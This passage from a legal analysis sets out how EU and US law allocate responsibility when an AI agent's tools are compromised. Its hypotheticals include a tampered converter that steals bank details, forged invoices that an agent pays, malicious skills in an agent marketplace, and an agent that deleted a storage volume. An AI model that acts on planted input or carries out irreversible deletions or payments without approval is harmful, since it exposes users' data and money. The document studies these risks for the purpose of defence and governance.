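| How the converter reached the firm | In the vendor's SBOM? | Who must check it under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed as part of the agent | Yes | The vendor |
| Built into the agent as a call to the author's computers | Perhaps only the code that makes the call | The vendor, much as for a component |
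| Added by an employee | No | Nobody |
| Found by the agent while running | No | Probably nobody, though the vendor must assess the discovery feature |

When an employee adds the free converter, its author and the registry are both exempt, and the vendor did not choose it. The firm is only a user, and changing the agent for its own use does not make it a manufacturer, because it does not supply the changed agent to anyone. The vendor must still design the agent with foreseeable additions in mind, but no one has to examine the converter itself.

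Recital 21 suggests a partial remedy. The Commission may set up voluntary programmes for attesting to the security of open-source software, and developers, users or public authorities could pay for the reviews. A shared review would suit a free converter that hundreds of small firms use, since none of them could justify the expense alone. It would have to apply to a specific version, because a review of version 1.4.1 is little help once the author has released 1.4.2.

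### Component lists for AI, and keeping them current

CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used SBOM formats, already have fields for AI models, including the type of model, its training data and its known limitations. People often call a list with such entries an AI bill of materials. CycloneDX can also describe an online service, such as a remote converter, including its provider, its address, whether it requires a login and what kinds of data flow in and out.

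Unlike a list of software components, an agent manifest is a file that describes an agent to other software. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, each agent has an "agent card" with its address, skills and login requirements. The card shows what the agent offers to others, but not which mailboxes or bank accounts it can use.

The most useful additions to the invoice agent's SBOM would be where each tool runs, which credentials it uses, what those credentials allow, and any limits on payments. The Commission could require some of these, because the Act lets it specify the format and elements of an SBOM. However, the firm issues the credentials and sets the limits, and the vendor may not know either. Fields that the vendor had to guess at would not make the SBOM more accurate.

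Orrick notes that manufacturers must keep their risk assessments and technical documentation up to date, even when an update is not a substantial modification. This partly answers the common objection that a component list made at release soon becomes stale for an agent whose tools change, because the vendor's records should reflect the vendor's own updates. But those records won't include changes the firm makes. If an employee connects a calendar two weeks after the purchase, the vendor's SBOM can be up to date and still omit it.

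The usual reply is to generate the list while the agent runs. The host could save its merged list of tools with the date and each server's address, and flag any changes from the day before. This list would include the employee's calendar and any tool the agent had found. But it would only be as current as the host's information, and the hosts Li and Gao studied could keep showing old descriptions.

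An inaccurate record is a harder problem than an outdated one. The host records the author's description of each tool, so a converter that steals files would still be listed as a converter. For software on the firm's own machine, the host could also record a fingerprint of the code. If the fingerprint changed, the firm would know that its last review no longer applied, though not what the author had changed. The host cannot do this for a remote tool, because it never receives the code.

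Even if the list is accurate, an agent could find a converter and send it 3,000 direct-debit forms before anyone reads the day's changes. To prevent this, the host would have to check each new tool against an approved list before the first call, and refuse the call if the tool was not approved. The Act requires a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risk, though it does not specifically require this check. Without this check, a vendor would struggle to show that level of security if its agent held a firm's bank login and could freely connect to strangers' tools.

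## EU financial and data protection rules: knowing one's suppliers

The Cyber Resilience Act does not require anyone to examine a free converter that an employee adds to the invoice agent. Two other EU laws place duties on the user of a service as well as its maker. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) holds banks, insurers and other financial companies responsible for the technology suppliers they rely on. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations of every kind are responsible for the companies that handle personal data for them.

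The invoice firm is not a financial company, so the GDPR applies to it but DORA does not. DORA is still relevant because it requires financial companies to keep a formal list of suppliers, and there is already some evidence of how well such lists work.

### DORA's register of contracts

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, covers information and communication technology (ICT) services. Recital 35, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), describes these as digital and data services provided "on an ongoing basis". An agent that a vendor runs for an insurer would be such a service, and so would the language model behind it.

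Under Article 28(3), a financial company must keep an up-to-date register of all its contracts for ICT services. It must mark the contracts that support "critical or important functions", roughly those whose failure would seriously harm the company or interrupt its services. Supervisors can ask for the full register at any time. The company must also report its new contracts at least once a year, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) says that submitting the register each year generally satisfies this duty. The company must separately give timely notice of planned contracts for critical functions.

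Before signing a contract, the company must identify the contract's risks, including the risk of depending too heavily on one supplier, and check that the supplier is suitable and free of conflicts of interest. It may sign only with suppliers that meet appropriate security standards. These rules are in *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, the chapter of DORA on suppliers.

The contract must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data and oblige the supplier to help after an incident. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its work, and let the company and its supervisor inspect and audit it without restriction. The contract must say whether the supplier may subcontract such work. If the supplier may, the company must assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop the company from monitoring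 the work.

Suppose a small insurer buys the invoice agent to pay its customers' claims, which is probably a critical function. Its register would include the contract with the vendor. The insurer would also have to ask the vendor about the company that supplies the language model and anyone who runs a tool remotely.

A similar register would have helped PocketOS a little. It would have included Railway, and checks before signing the contract could have revealed how Railway stored its backups. But the register lists contracts rather than credentials, so it would not have included the forgotten token.

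### How the registers have fared

In 2024 the EU's financial supervisors held a trial with roughly 1,000 registers, and few passed every data check. The results show that many companies found it hard to complete the form correctly, even in an industry used to supervision. However, a register can fail a check over something as small as a missing code, so a failure may not be serious.

Supervisors have since become stricter. BVI, Germany's investment fund association, reported in its notice *Information Einreichungsperiode Informationsregister 2026* that in the German round of 2026 a register counted as filed only once it passed the EU's validation rules. Companies whose registers failed received a list of errors and had to file again. Malta's supervisor, the MFSA, announced further checks in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on Digital Operational Resilience for the Financial Sector* (2026).

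In Luxembourg, only 40% of the companies concerned had filed their registers by 16 March 2026, about two weeks before the deadline, according to *DORA* (2026) by the CSSF, the country's supervisor. Many companies file at the last moment, so the figure is weak evidence of the quality of their registers.

A register can pass every validation check and still be incomplete, because the checks detect empty fields and invalid codes but not a supplier that the company forgot to list. Companies can easily forget the suppliers that provide an agent's tools.

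Even so, supervisors used the registers in November 2025 to designate 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, which brings these companies under direct EU oversight. They include large cloud companies and data centre operators, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the supervisors started from the register data, then assessed how many important institutions depended on each supplier and how easily another could replace it. A single bank could not have told from its own contracts how many other banks relied on the same cloud company.

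It is much harder to tell whether the registers prevent harm. Financial companies reported 3,383 major ICT incidents for 2025, an average of 0.18 per company, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that dependence on third parties led to nearly a third of them. These are the first figures under DORA's reporting system, so there is no earlier year to compare them with, and a rise next year could mean only that companies had become better at reporting.

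### What the GDPR asks of the invoice firm

The GDPR calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf a processor. The invoice firm is the controller of its 3,000 customers' bank details, assuming that the customers are individuals. If the vendor runs the agent as an online service, the vendor is a processor, and the model provider is a sub-processor working for the vendor. Four articles matter most here:

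- **Article 30** requires the firm to keep a record of how it uses personal data, including the kinds of data and the kinds of recipients.
- **Article 28** allows the firm to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and requires a contract with each. A processor needs the firm's written authorisation before it brings in a sub-processor. If the firm has given a general authorisation, the processor must announce each new sub-processor so that the firm can object.
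- **Article 35** requires an impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to put people at high risk.
- **Article 82** gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR.

Article 30, as adopted in 2016, exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees unless they regularly process personal data. The firm has 200 employees but regularly handles direct-debit forms, so this exemption would not cover it. The European Commission proposed a wider exemption in 2025.

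Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if several controllers and processors are responsible for the same damage, a customer can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. Processors have somewhat more protection, because they are liable only if they broke the GDPR's rules for processors or acted against the controller's instructions.

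The customers could therefore claim from the invoice firm without tracing the thieves if the firm had broken the GDPR, for example through poor security, and the customers had suffered damage. The article does little to help the firm recover its own EUR 60,000, because the GDPR protects people's data rather than companies' money.

### The Spanish and Dutch authorities on agents

Two national authorities addressed agents directly in February 2026. On 12 February, the Dutch data protection authority warned against using OpenClaw and similar systems. OpenClaw is an open-source agent whose skills marketplace had contained hundreds of malicious add-ons. Users give such agents full access to their computer, including email, files and online services. The authority saw major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and strangers gaining remote control, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags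 open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* (2026).

The Spanish authority, the AEPD, was more welcoming. It published its guidance on 18 February, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), warns against both irrational rejection and uncritical acceptance of agents. It treats an agent as a means the controller has chosen, so the controller remains responsible for what the agent does with personal data and cannot pass that responsibility to the employee who supervises the agent.

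The guidance classifies the outside services an agent uses mainly by the data they receive. A service that only supplies opening hours or share prices, and cannot link the request to a user, has no role under the GDPR. A service that receives personal data to carry out part of the controller's task is a processor. Some recipients are controllers in their own right, such as an insurance company that receives the cost of treatment from a clinic's agent. The invoice agent's converter could therefore have no role when it receives a product brochure but be a processor when it receives a direct-debit form.

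The controller must document where data flows, identify every third party involved and determine its role. AEPD also expects controllers to update their Article 30 record when an agent takes over a task, for instance if the data now goes to new recipients or other countries. Using an agent does not automatically require an impact assessment, but if the task already had one, the controller should review it. The invoice firm would be wise to do one anyway, because its agent handles thousands of bank details and can act alone.

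AEPD recognises in its guidance that suppliers of online services often change their terms unilaterally, and sometimes change the service itself without notice. It therefore wants controllers to recheck the terms throughout the agent's life, and suggests that an agent could do some of this checking automatically. That would help a small firm keep up with the terms of dozens of suppliers, but it would not have caught the change to the converter, because the author changed the code and not the terms.

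### The rule of 2

The best-known part of the Spanish guidance is a quick test for dangerous combinations. It began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and Meta and others later adapted it to agents. Under the rule of 2, an agent should never do all three of these things without human supervision:

1. process information from sources that nobody controls, such as incoming email
2. access sensitive information
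3. take actions automatically.

This rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third item covers any automatic action with an effect inside or outside the organisation, not only sending data out. The rule therefore covers a fraudulent payment even if no data leaks.

The invoice agent fails the test. Anyone can email it, it can open the accounts, and it can send EUR 10,000 without approval. The firm could pass the test by removing any one of the three abilities, but each choice would protect it against a different part of the fraud:

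| What the firm changes | What this means for the invoice agent | Likely effect on the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic actions | An employee approves each payment | Could stop the forged invoices if the employee notices the new account numbers; the converter still copies the forms |
| No uncontrolled input | The agent reads only invoices that the firm has verified | Stops the forged invoices; the converter still copies the forms |
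| No sensitive information | The agent cannot open customers' bank details | Protects the customers; the agent may still pay forged invoices |

None of these changes deals directly with the converter, because the rule does not cover whether the tools are trustworthy. The guidance partly fills this gap elsewhere by describing calls to tools and internet services as partial outputs of the agent. On that view, sending a form to a remote converter is an automatic action, and the firm should control it like any other. A converter on the firm's own machine would be easier to overlook, since the form does not appear to leave the firm.

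The rule of 2 would not clearly have prevented the PocketOS deletion either. That agent could reach sensitive data and act by itself, but no outsider had given it malicious text. The guidance also recommends that a person approve irreversible actions such as permanent deletions and payments, and that recommendation fits the case much better. AEPD presents the rule of 2 as a minimum focused on security, which does not address other GDPR duties such as keeping data accurate and using no more of it than necessary.

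### When the agent chooses the supplier

DORA and the GDPR assume that somebody at the organisation selects each supplier, but an agent with dynamic tool discovery can select one itself during a task. The AEPD warns that an agent might also give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf to get access to a service, whether by mistake or because of an attack.

Under the GDPR, the agent can create a supplier relationship that nobody has approved. On the Spanish authority's reading, a service's role depends on what it does with the data, whether or not anyone has signed a contract. If the invoice agent finds a remote converter and sends it a direct-debit form, the converter's operator becomes a processor. The firm has then broken the rule, because it has a processor without the contract that Article 28 requires.

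If the vendor instead runs the agent as an online service, its system has brought in a sub-processor, for which the vendor needed the firm's authorisation. A general authorisation would not solve this, because the vendor must still announce a new sub-processor early enough for the firm to object, and the agent may send the form within seconds of finding the tool.

DORA handles the same event less well because its register is a list of contracts. Glama's copy of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956*, which sets the detailed rules for the register, defines a direct provider as one that "signed a contractual arrangement". If the insurer's agent used a free online converter without anyone agreeing to terms, the converter might not belong in the register. A single use might not even count as an ICT service, since recital 35 refers to services provided on an ongoing basis, though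 daily use probably would. If the agent accepted the converter's terms and this bound the insurer, the insurer would have a contract without having done the checks that should come first.

The insurer stays fully responsible for its duties under DORA in each case. Suppliers that nobody checked are also the most likely to be missing from the register, which is a problem for supervisors.

| Where the converter runs and how it arrived | GDPR, for the invoice firm | DORA, for an insurer with the same agent |
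|---|---|---|
| On the user's own computer | The author has no role if he receives no data; the firm must keep the data secure | Free software without a service contract is probably not in the register; the insurer must still manage the risk |
| Remotely, chosen by a vendor that hosts the agent | Sub-processor; the vendor needs the firm's authorisation | Subcontractor; the insurer must consider the chain if the function is critical |
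| Remotely, added by an employee | Processor; the firm needs a contract | Belongs in the register if the employee agreed to a contract for an ongoing service |
| Remotely, found by the agent | Processor without a contract; the firm is in breach, or the vendor if it hosts the agent | May be missing from the register |

In the first row, the author receives no data until the harmful version copies forms to his server. Stealing them does not make him the firm's processor. The firm has suffered a data breach, and its liability would depend largely on whether its security was adequate. Blocking the converter's internet connection would be strong evidence of adequate security.

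The Spanish authority proposes a list of approved services, much like the one the cyber-security agencies recommend. Its list also records how far the organisation trusts each service, and each task can have its own shorter list. The restriction would cause the firm little inconvenience, because an invoice agent rarely needs a new converter before an employee has time to check it.

### Small firms and their suppliers

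The main strength of both laws is that one party is always answerable to outsiders. A Dutch parliamentary document lists unclear responsibility for what an AI assistant does as a risk. For personal data, the GDPR largely settles who is responsible, because the controller cannot blame the agent, say that it never chose the tool, or reduce its duties by not checking. Singapore's framework for agents takes a similar position. The GDPR also applies to the invoice agent, even though the AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems do not.

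A small firm's responsibility for its suppliers does not give it any power over them. A company with 200 employees cannot inspect a model provider's security, and it will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms. Even financial companies often find it difficult to negotiate suitable terms and to enforce audit rights already in their contracts, as Recital 28 of DORA acknowledges. The Spanish authority advises controllers to collect evidence beyond the paperwork in riskier cases, for example by running tests and studying incidents at other organisations. This is good advice, but following it requires expertise that the invoice firm hoped to do without when it bought the agent.

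DORA reduces the problem by letting companies share the work. They can use a pool of auditors to inspect a supplier, and very small companies can agree to rely on an independent auditor the supplier appoints. For the 19 critical suppliers, EU authorities do some of the examining themselves. Officials meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under this oversight too, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). A thorough inspection of a model provider would be far more useful than many questionnaires from small insurers.

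Direct oversight has limits, however. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. Direct oversight would also never cover the author of a free converter, because supervisors designate suppliers on which much of the financial sector depends. The invoice firm cannot rely on a similar central inspection under the GDPR, although a processor can use a voluntary certificate or code of conduct as evidence of its guarantees.

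It is fair to hold the firm responsible for sending its customers' bank details to a stranger's computer. The firm could have prevented this without auditing the stranger, by refusing to use a remote converter or limiting the agent to an approved list. Holding the firm responsible for a hidden weakness in the language model is harder to justify, because it could neither detect nor remove the weakness. Article 82 lets a firm that has compensated its customers recover part of the money from a processor that shares responsibility, but the firm would first have to prove what went wrong inside a much larger company's systems.

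## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays for a defective component

Under the GDPR, the invoice firm's customers can claim compensation only if a company broke the data protection rules. Product liability applies even if the company did nothing wrong, which is why it is called liability without fault, or strict liability. If a defective kettle burns someone, its manufacturer must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

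The EU has had product liability rules since 1985, but it was long disputed whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles this by defining software as a product. Under its preamble, this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An invoice agent that runs only in a web browser is therefore a product under the directive, although it is usually outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

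A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how other products might foreseeably affect it, and whether it can learn or acquire new features after its sale. Both factors are relevant to agents that connect to other people's tools. A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe merely by adding warnings.

### Start date and national laws

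The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December. Under the original text, the old rules covered only products released before 9 December and the new rules only those released after it, so neither covered a product released on that day. An agent sold earlier stays under the old rules unless a substantial modification, which can be a software update, makes it a new product.

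Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of all 27 states, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

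At least four states are therefore ready, and several others will probably be late. In a state that is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company directly under the Directive. Courts there would apply the older national law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### Why the invoice firm recovers nothing

The invoice firm cannot use the Directive to recover its EUR 60,000. Article 5 gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning human beings, and the firm is a company. A self-employed plumber who lost money the same way would be a natural person but would still recover nothing, because Article 6 covers only three types of damage:

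- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Article 6 also provides compensation for "all material losses", but only if they result from one of the three types of damage. It therefore covers wages lost because of an injury but not a payment to a thief. The preamble confirms that "pure economic loss" does not by itself trigger liability, so purely financial harm from an AI agent is not covered.

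The 3,000 customers are natural persons, but the converter copied their bank details without destroying them. The Directive's preamble distinguishes destruction of data from leaks, which it leaves to data protection law. A customer might still have a claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological illness, since that is a personal injury, but ordinary worry would not be enough. If the thieves took money from a customer's account, that too would be pure economic loss.

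A European company in PocketOS's position would also recover nothing for its deleted database, because the Directive excludes data used for work, even if it is also used privately. The Directive does cover property used for both work and private life, such as a laptop.

### A consumer's destroyed files

Suppose in 2027 the vendor releases a household edition of its agent. A retired teacher installs it on her laptop to file her bills. A new version of the converter overwrites every folder it opens, and she loses twenty years of photographs and letters. She has no backup, so she pays a recovery company EUR 2,000, and it restores about half of the files.

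She can claim the EUR 2,000, because the Directive covers the cost of recovering or restoring data. The permanently lost photographs are harder to value, since most had no market price. She can claim for their sentimental value only if her country's law compensates such losses. If she had kept a backup and restored the files at no cost, she might have had no material loss.

If the converter came with the agent, the teacher can claim from the vendor. Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable for damage from a defective component built into its product, or connected to it, within the manufacturer's control. A component can also be a "related service", a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A remote converter that the vendor chose would fit this definition, because the agent could not read scans without it. The Directive is clearer here than the Cyber Resilience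 Act, under which a ready-made remote service is not part of the product.

If a company makes the converter, that company is liable too. The directive does not hold an unpaid author liable for free, open-source software published outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is solely liable for the software's defects. The exemption in the Cyber Resilience Act follows the same reasoning. An author who overwrites people's files on purpose could still be liable under ordinary national law.

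The language model may also be a component. Suppose the converter works properly but the model deletes the folder while tidying it, much as the PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume. The teacher could claim from the vendor and perhaps from the model provider. The model provider would probably argue that the vendor caused the defect by letting the agent delete files without confirmation. Article 11 allows this defence when the defect comes from the design of the finished product and not from the component.

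### Defects that appear after the sale

The harmful version of the converter did not exist when the teacher bought the agent. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety.

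A manufacturer controls a component if it connects or supplies the component, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. The same applies to updates. If the vendor set its agent to fetch the newest converter automatically, it authorised those updates and would find it hard to deny control. A vendor that pinned version 1.4.1 could deny control much more easily if the teacher had installed version 1.4.2 herself.

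The vendor also cannot reduce what it owes the teacher by blaming the person who tampered with the converter. Under Article 13, liability for a defective product stays the same when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. A converter maker might have a better defence if thieves had hijacked its account and published the harmful version, because it could argue that it never released that version.

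The teacher's own negligence can reduce her compensation, for example if she ignored an update that would have prevented the loss. The vendor might argue that her lack of a backup was also negligent. That argument seems weak against a private person who bought an agent to file bills, though a court could disagree.

Another defence for the vendor is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the defence does not help a vendor that never looked. Koi's scanner found the harmful change in postmark-mcp by comparing versions, so a vendor could hardly claim that a similar change in its converter was undiscoverable. According to Reed Smith, the defence will not be available in Finland.

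### When the agent found the converter itself

If the teacher had added the converter herself, the vendor would probably not have had control over it. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. The teacher could then claim compensation from a company that made the converter, but not from an unpaid author.

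It is unclear whether the same applies when the agent finds and connects the converter during a task. The argument that the converter was outside the vendor's control starts from the same passage of the preamble. The vendor did not select the converter and may never have heard of it. It made connecting to tools technically possible and did not prohibit this one. Consent also normally means agreeing to something in particular. On this reading, a vendor that allowed dynamic discovery would be no more responsible for a stranger's tool than a computer maker is for the programs its customers install.

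The opposite reading relies on the definition of control, which includes connections that the manufacturer "performs". The vendor's software, not the user, found and selected the converter and sent it the files, as the vendor had designed it to do. In an example from the preamble, the maker of a smart television is liable for defects in a video app that it presents as part of the television, even though the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. A vendor that advertises an agent which "finds the tools it needs" likewise presents those tools as part of what it sells.

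The second reading is more convincing when the agent connects to tools without asking, because the passage about technical possibility makes most sense when someone other than the manufacturer decides to use that possibility. If the agent had shown the teacher the converter's name and author and she had approved it, the vendor's case would be much stronger, though a hurried click on a vague message should count for little.

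The teacher may have a claim even if the converter was outside the vendor's control. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. She could argue that the agent itself was defective because it let an unknown tool overwrite her folders. She would then have to prove that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If the converter was within the vendor's control, proving that the converter was defective would be enough. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the first judgments to show when software errors lead to compensation.

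### Modifiers, importers and registries

A company can become liable as a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product and then supplying it or putting it into service. The test for a substantial modification comes from product safety law, including the AI Act where that applies. Where no such law sets a threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger.

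A reseller that added a file-deletion tool to the household agent and sold it under the same name could easily meet this test. The teacher would not become a manufacturer by adding a tool, because her use is private. The invoice firm's position is less certain. It would put a heavily modified agent to commercial use, and the preamble treats a substantially modified product as new. But the firm's status would matter only if the agent then injured someone or damaged private property or data.

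If the vendor is outside the EU, the teacher can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a buyer of physical goods can claim from the company that stores and ships them, but this is little help with software that is downloaded. A consumer who downloads an agent directly from a small vendor outside the EU may have nobody in the EU to sue.

An online platform that lets consumers make contracts with traders is liable only if it presents the product so that an average consumer would believe the platform itself, or a trader under its control, provides it. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by identifying a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within one month of the injured person's request.

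The official MCP Registry would almost certainly not qualify, because it is a catalogue that does not arrange sales. A commercial app store that sold the converter under its own branding might qualify, so it would have good reason to collect publishers' legal names and addresses. A registry that supplies tools as a business could also count as a distributor, and distributors are liable if they fail to answer the same request in time.

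The rules for distributors may be stricter in Denmark. Reed Smith reports that Denmark proposes to keep its own rule, under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. A court may have to decide whether the Directive permits this, because member states generally cannot offer more protection than the Directive does.

### Who can recover from whom

As under the GDPR, the teacher can claim the full EUR 2,000 from any one of the liable companies, which lawyers call joint and several liability. She does not have to work out whether the vendor or the converter company was more to blame, and she can still claim the full amount from another liable company if one goes bankrupt. National law determines how much the company that pays can recover from the others.

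The result depends on who wrote the converter and how it reached her laptop:

| How the converter arrived | A company makes it | An unpaid author publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Installed as part of the agent | The teacher can claim everything from either the vendor or the company; whichever pays can seek a contribution | The vendor pays and has no claim against the author under the Directive |
| Added by the teacher | The company pays; the vendor is liable only if the agent itself was defective | Nobody pays for the converter's defect; the vendor is liable only if the agent itself was defective |
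| Found by the agent | The company pays; the vendor is also liable if it had control of the connection or the agent was defective | The vendor pays if it had control of the connection or the agent was defective; otherwise nobody pays |

Under Article 12, the vendor cannot recover from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a small enterprise when it released the component and the vendor waived the claim by contract. Small enterprises have fewer than 50 employees and limited turnover. The waiver does not affect the teacher, who can still claim from both the vendor and the component maker.

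This is a sensible way to support small tool makers, since one claim from a large vendor's customers could ruin them. But it weakens the financial pressure on them, even though they know the code best. A vendor that gives up its claim should ask for something in return, such as advance notice of new versions. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts allocate responsibility for security updates and give them access to the information they would need in court.

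Neither a contract nor national law can limit or cap what a liable company owes the injured person. If nobody is liable, or the liable companies are insolvent, a member state can choose to pay victims from a compensation scheme.

### Proving what happened inside the agent

The teacher knows only that her files disappeared. The vendor has the list of components, the converter company has the code, and the model provider may have records of the requests. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document.

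A company may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it already holds. A vendor with scattered records of its agent's tools could therefore have to assemble an inventory for the court. Keeping an inventory from the start would make this much easier.

If the vendor withholds the evidence, the court must presume that the agent was defective. Article 10 provides for the same presumption in two other situations:

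- The agent breaks mandatory safety requirements that are meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. A failure to keep legally required logs can count.
- The agent obviously malfunctions during foreseeable use. An agent that destroys photographs while filing bills comes close to the preamble's example of a glass bottle that explodes.

A broader rule for technically complex cases may also help the teacher. If she would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. This matters for agents because, in the experiment cited by Nugteren, even experts with complete logs struggled to identify which part of a system had failed. According to Reed Smith, the proposed laws in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", so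 claimants might qualify more easily there. The company can rebut each of these presumptions with its own evidence.

These rules require disclosure from the company being sued but leave disclosure by third parties to national law, a gap that particularly affects tool chains. If the teacher sues only the vendor, she may not get the converter company's code or the model provider's records. She could sue all of them, but that would cost more and she would face more lawyers.

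*Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), by DIHK, Germany's national chamber of commerce, argues that the disclosure rules will force firms to prepare elaborate documentation to guard against claimants who are fishing for information. This could burden a small vendor. But for agents, some of that documentation is the inventory that a careful vendor should keep anyway, and courts can use the plausibility test and the limit on disclosure to refuse speculative requests.

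### Does the vendor have a reason to know its components?

A vendor that sells to consumers has a strong incentive to keep track of its components, because it is liable for defects in every one it builds in, including free ones whose developers owe nothing. It cannot escape liability by blaming a thief, citing its terms of sale or pleading ignorance of a defect it could have discovered. Listing components, fixing their versions and testing each update cost far less than a few thousand claims for ruined family archives. Januschewsky thinks the new rules matter more than the AI Act to small businesses that build their own software, which is plausible for those that sell consumer apps.

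The incentive is much weaker for agents that companies use internally. When these agents cause harm, the victims are usually businesses that lose money, work data or confidential information, and the Directive covers none of these losses. The vendor of the invoice agent could leave the converter unexamined for years with no realistic prospect of a claim under these rules.

Even with consumers, the vendor can reduce its liability by building in fewer tools. It could sell an agent with almost no tools, recommend a dozen free converters and let each user install one. The preamble expressly allows a manufacturer to recommend brands without being treated as controlling them, so the vendor would avoid liability while its customers used the same tools with less scrutiny. A court could limit this by finding an agent defective if it gives every new tool access to all files. Similarly, if tools that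 an agent finds by itself count as outside the vendor's control, the vendor would have a legal reason to replace tested components with automatic discovery.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped the invoice firm. It dealt with claims based on fault, where the claimant must show that somebody acted wrongly. It would have covered companies as well as individuals, and any type of damage that national law compensates.

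Under the proposal, if a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, a court could have presumed that the breach led to what the AI system did. For systems that are not high-risk, such as the invoice agent, the presumption would have applied only where the court found this link excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

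The invoice firm would still have had to prove that the vendor broke such a duty, and some countries restrict claims for purely financial loss. The presumption might have helped with the six forged payments, because the agent made them. It would have fitted the theft of the bank details less well, because an ordinary converter, not an AI system, copied them.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act gives the invoice firm no right to sue. The firm can still bring claims under its contract with the vendor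 or under national rules on fault, which the Product Liability Directive leaves in place, but it would have to prove its case without the Directive's presumptions.

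## United States: negligence, contracts and California's AB 316

The United States has no general federal law on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Claimants rely mainly on state law, much of which courts developed long before software existed. Suppose the invoice firm, its vendor and its 3,000 customers are all in California. The firm has lost the equivalent of EUR 60,000, and thieves have the customers' bank details.

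### Negligence and the duty to find out

Most claims by injured outsiders would be for negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person, and that this carelessness caused harm of a foreseeable kind. In California, people are responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured party was also careless, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators.

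The customers could sue the firm for failing to protect their data, though they would usually have to show a real loss, such as money missing from their accounts. The firm would find it harder to sue its vendor for negligence, because American courts are generally reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses, especially between businesses that could have divided the risk in a contract. The firm's best claim against the vendor is probably for breach of contract.

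A company cannot defeat a negligence claim just by saying it did not know what its agent could reach, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have known. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

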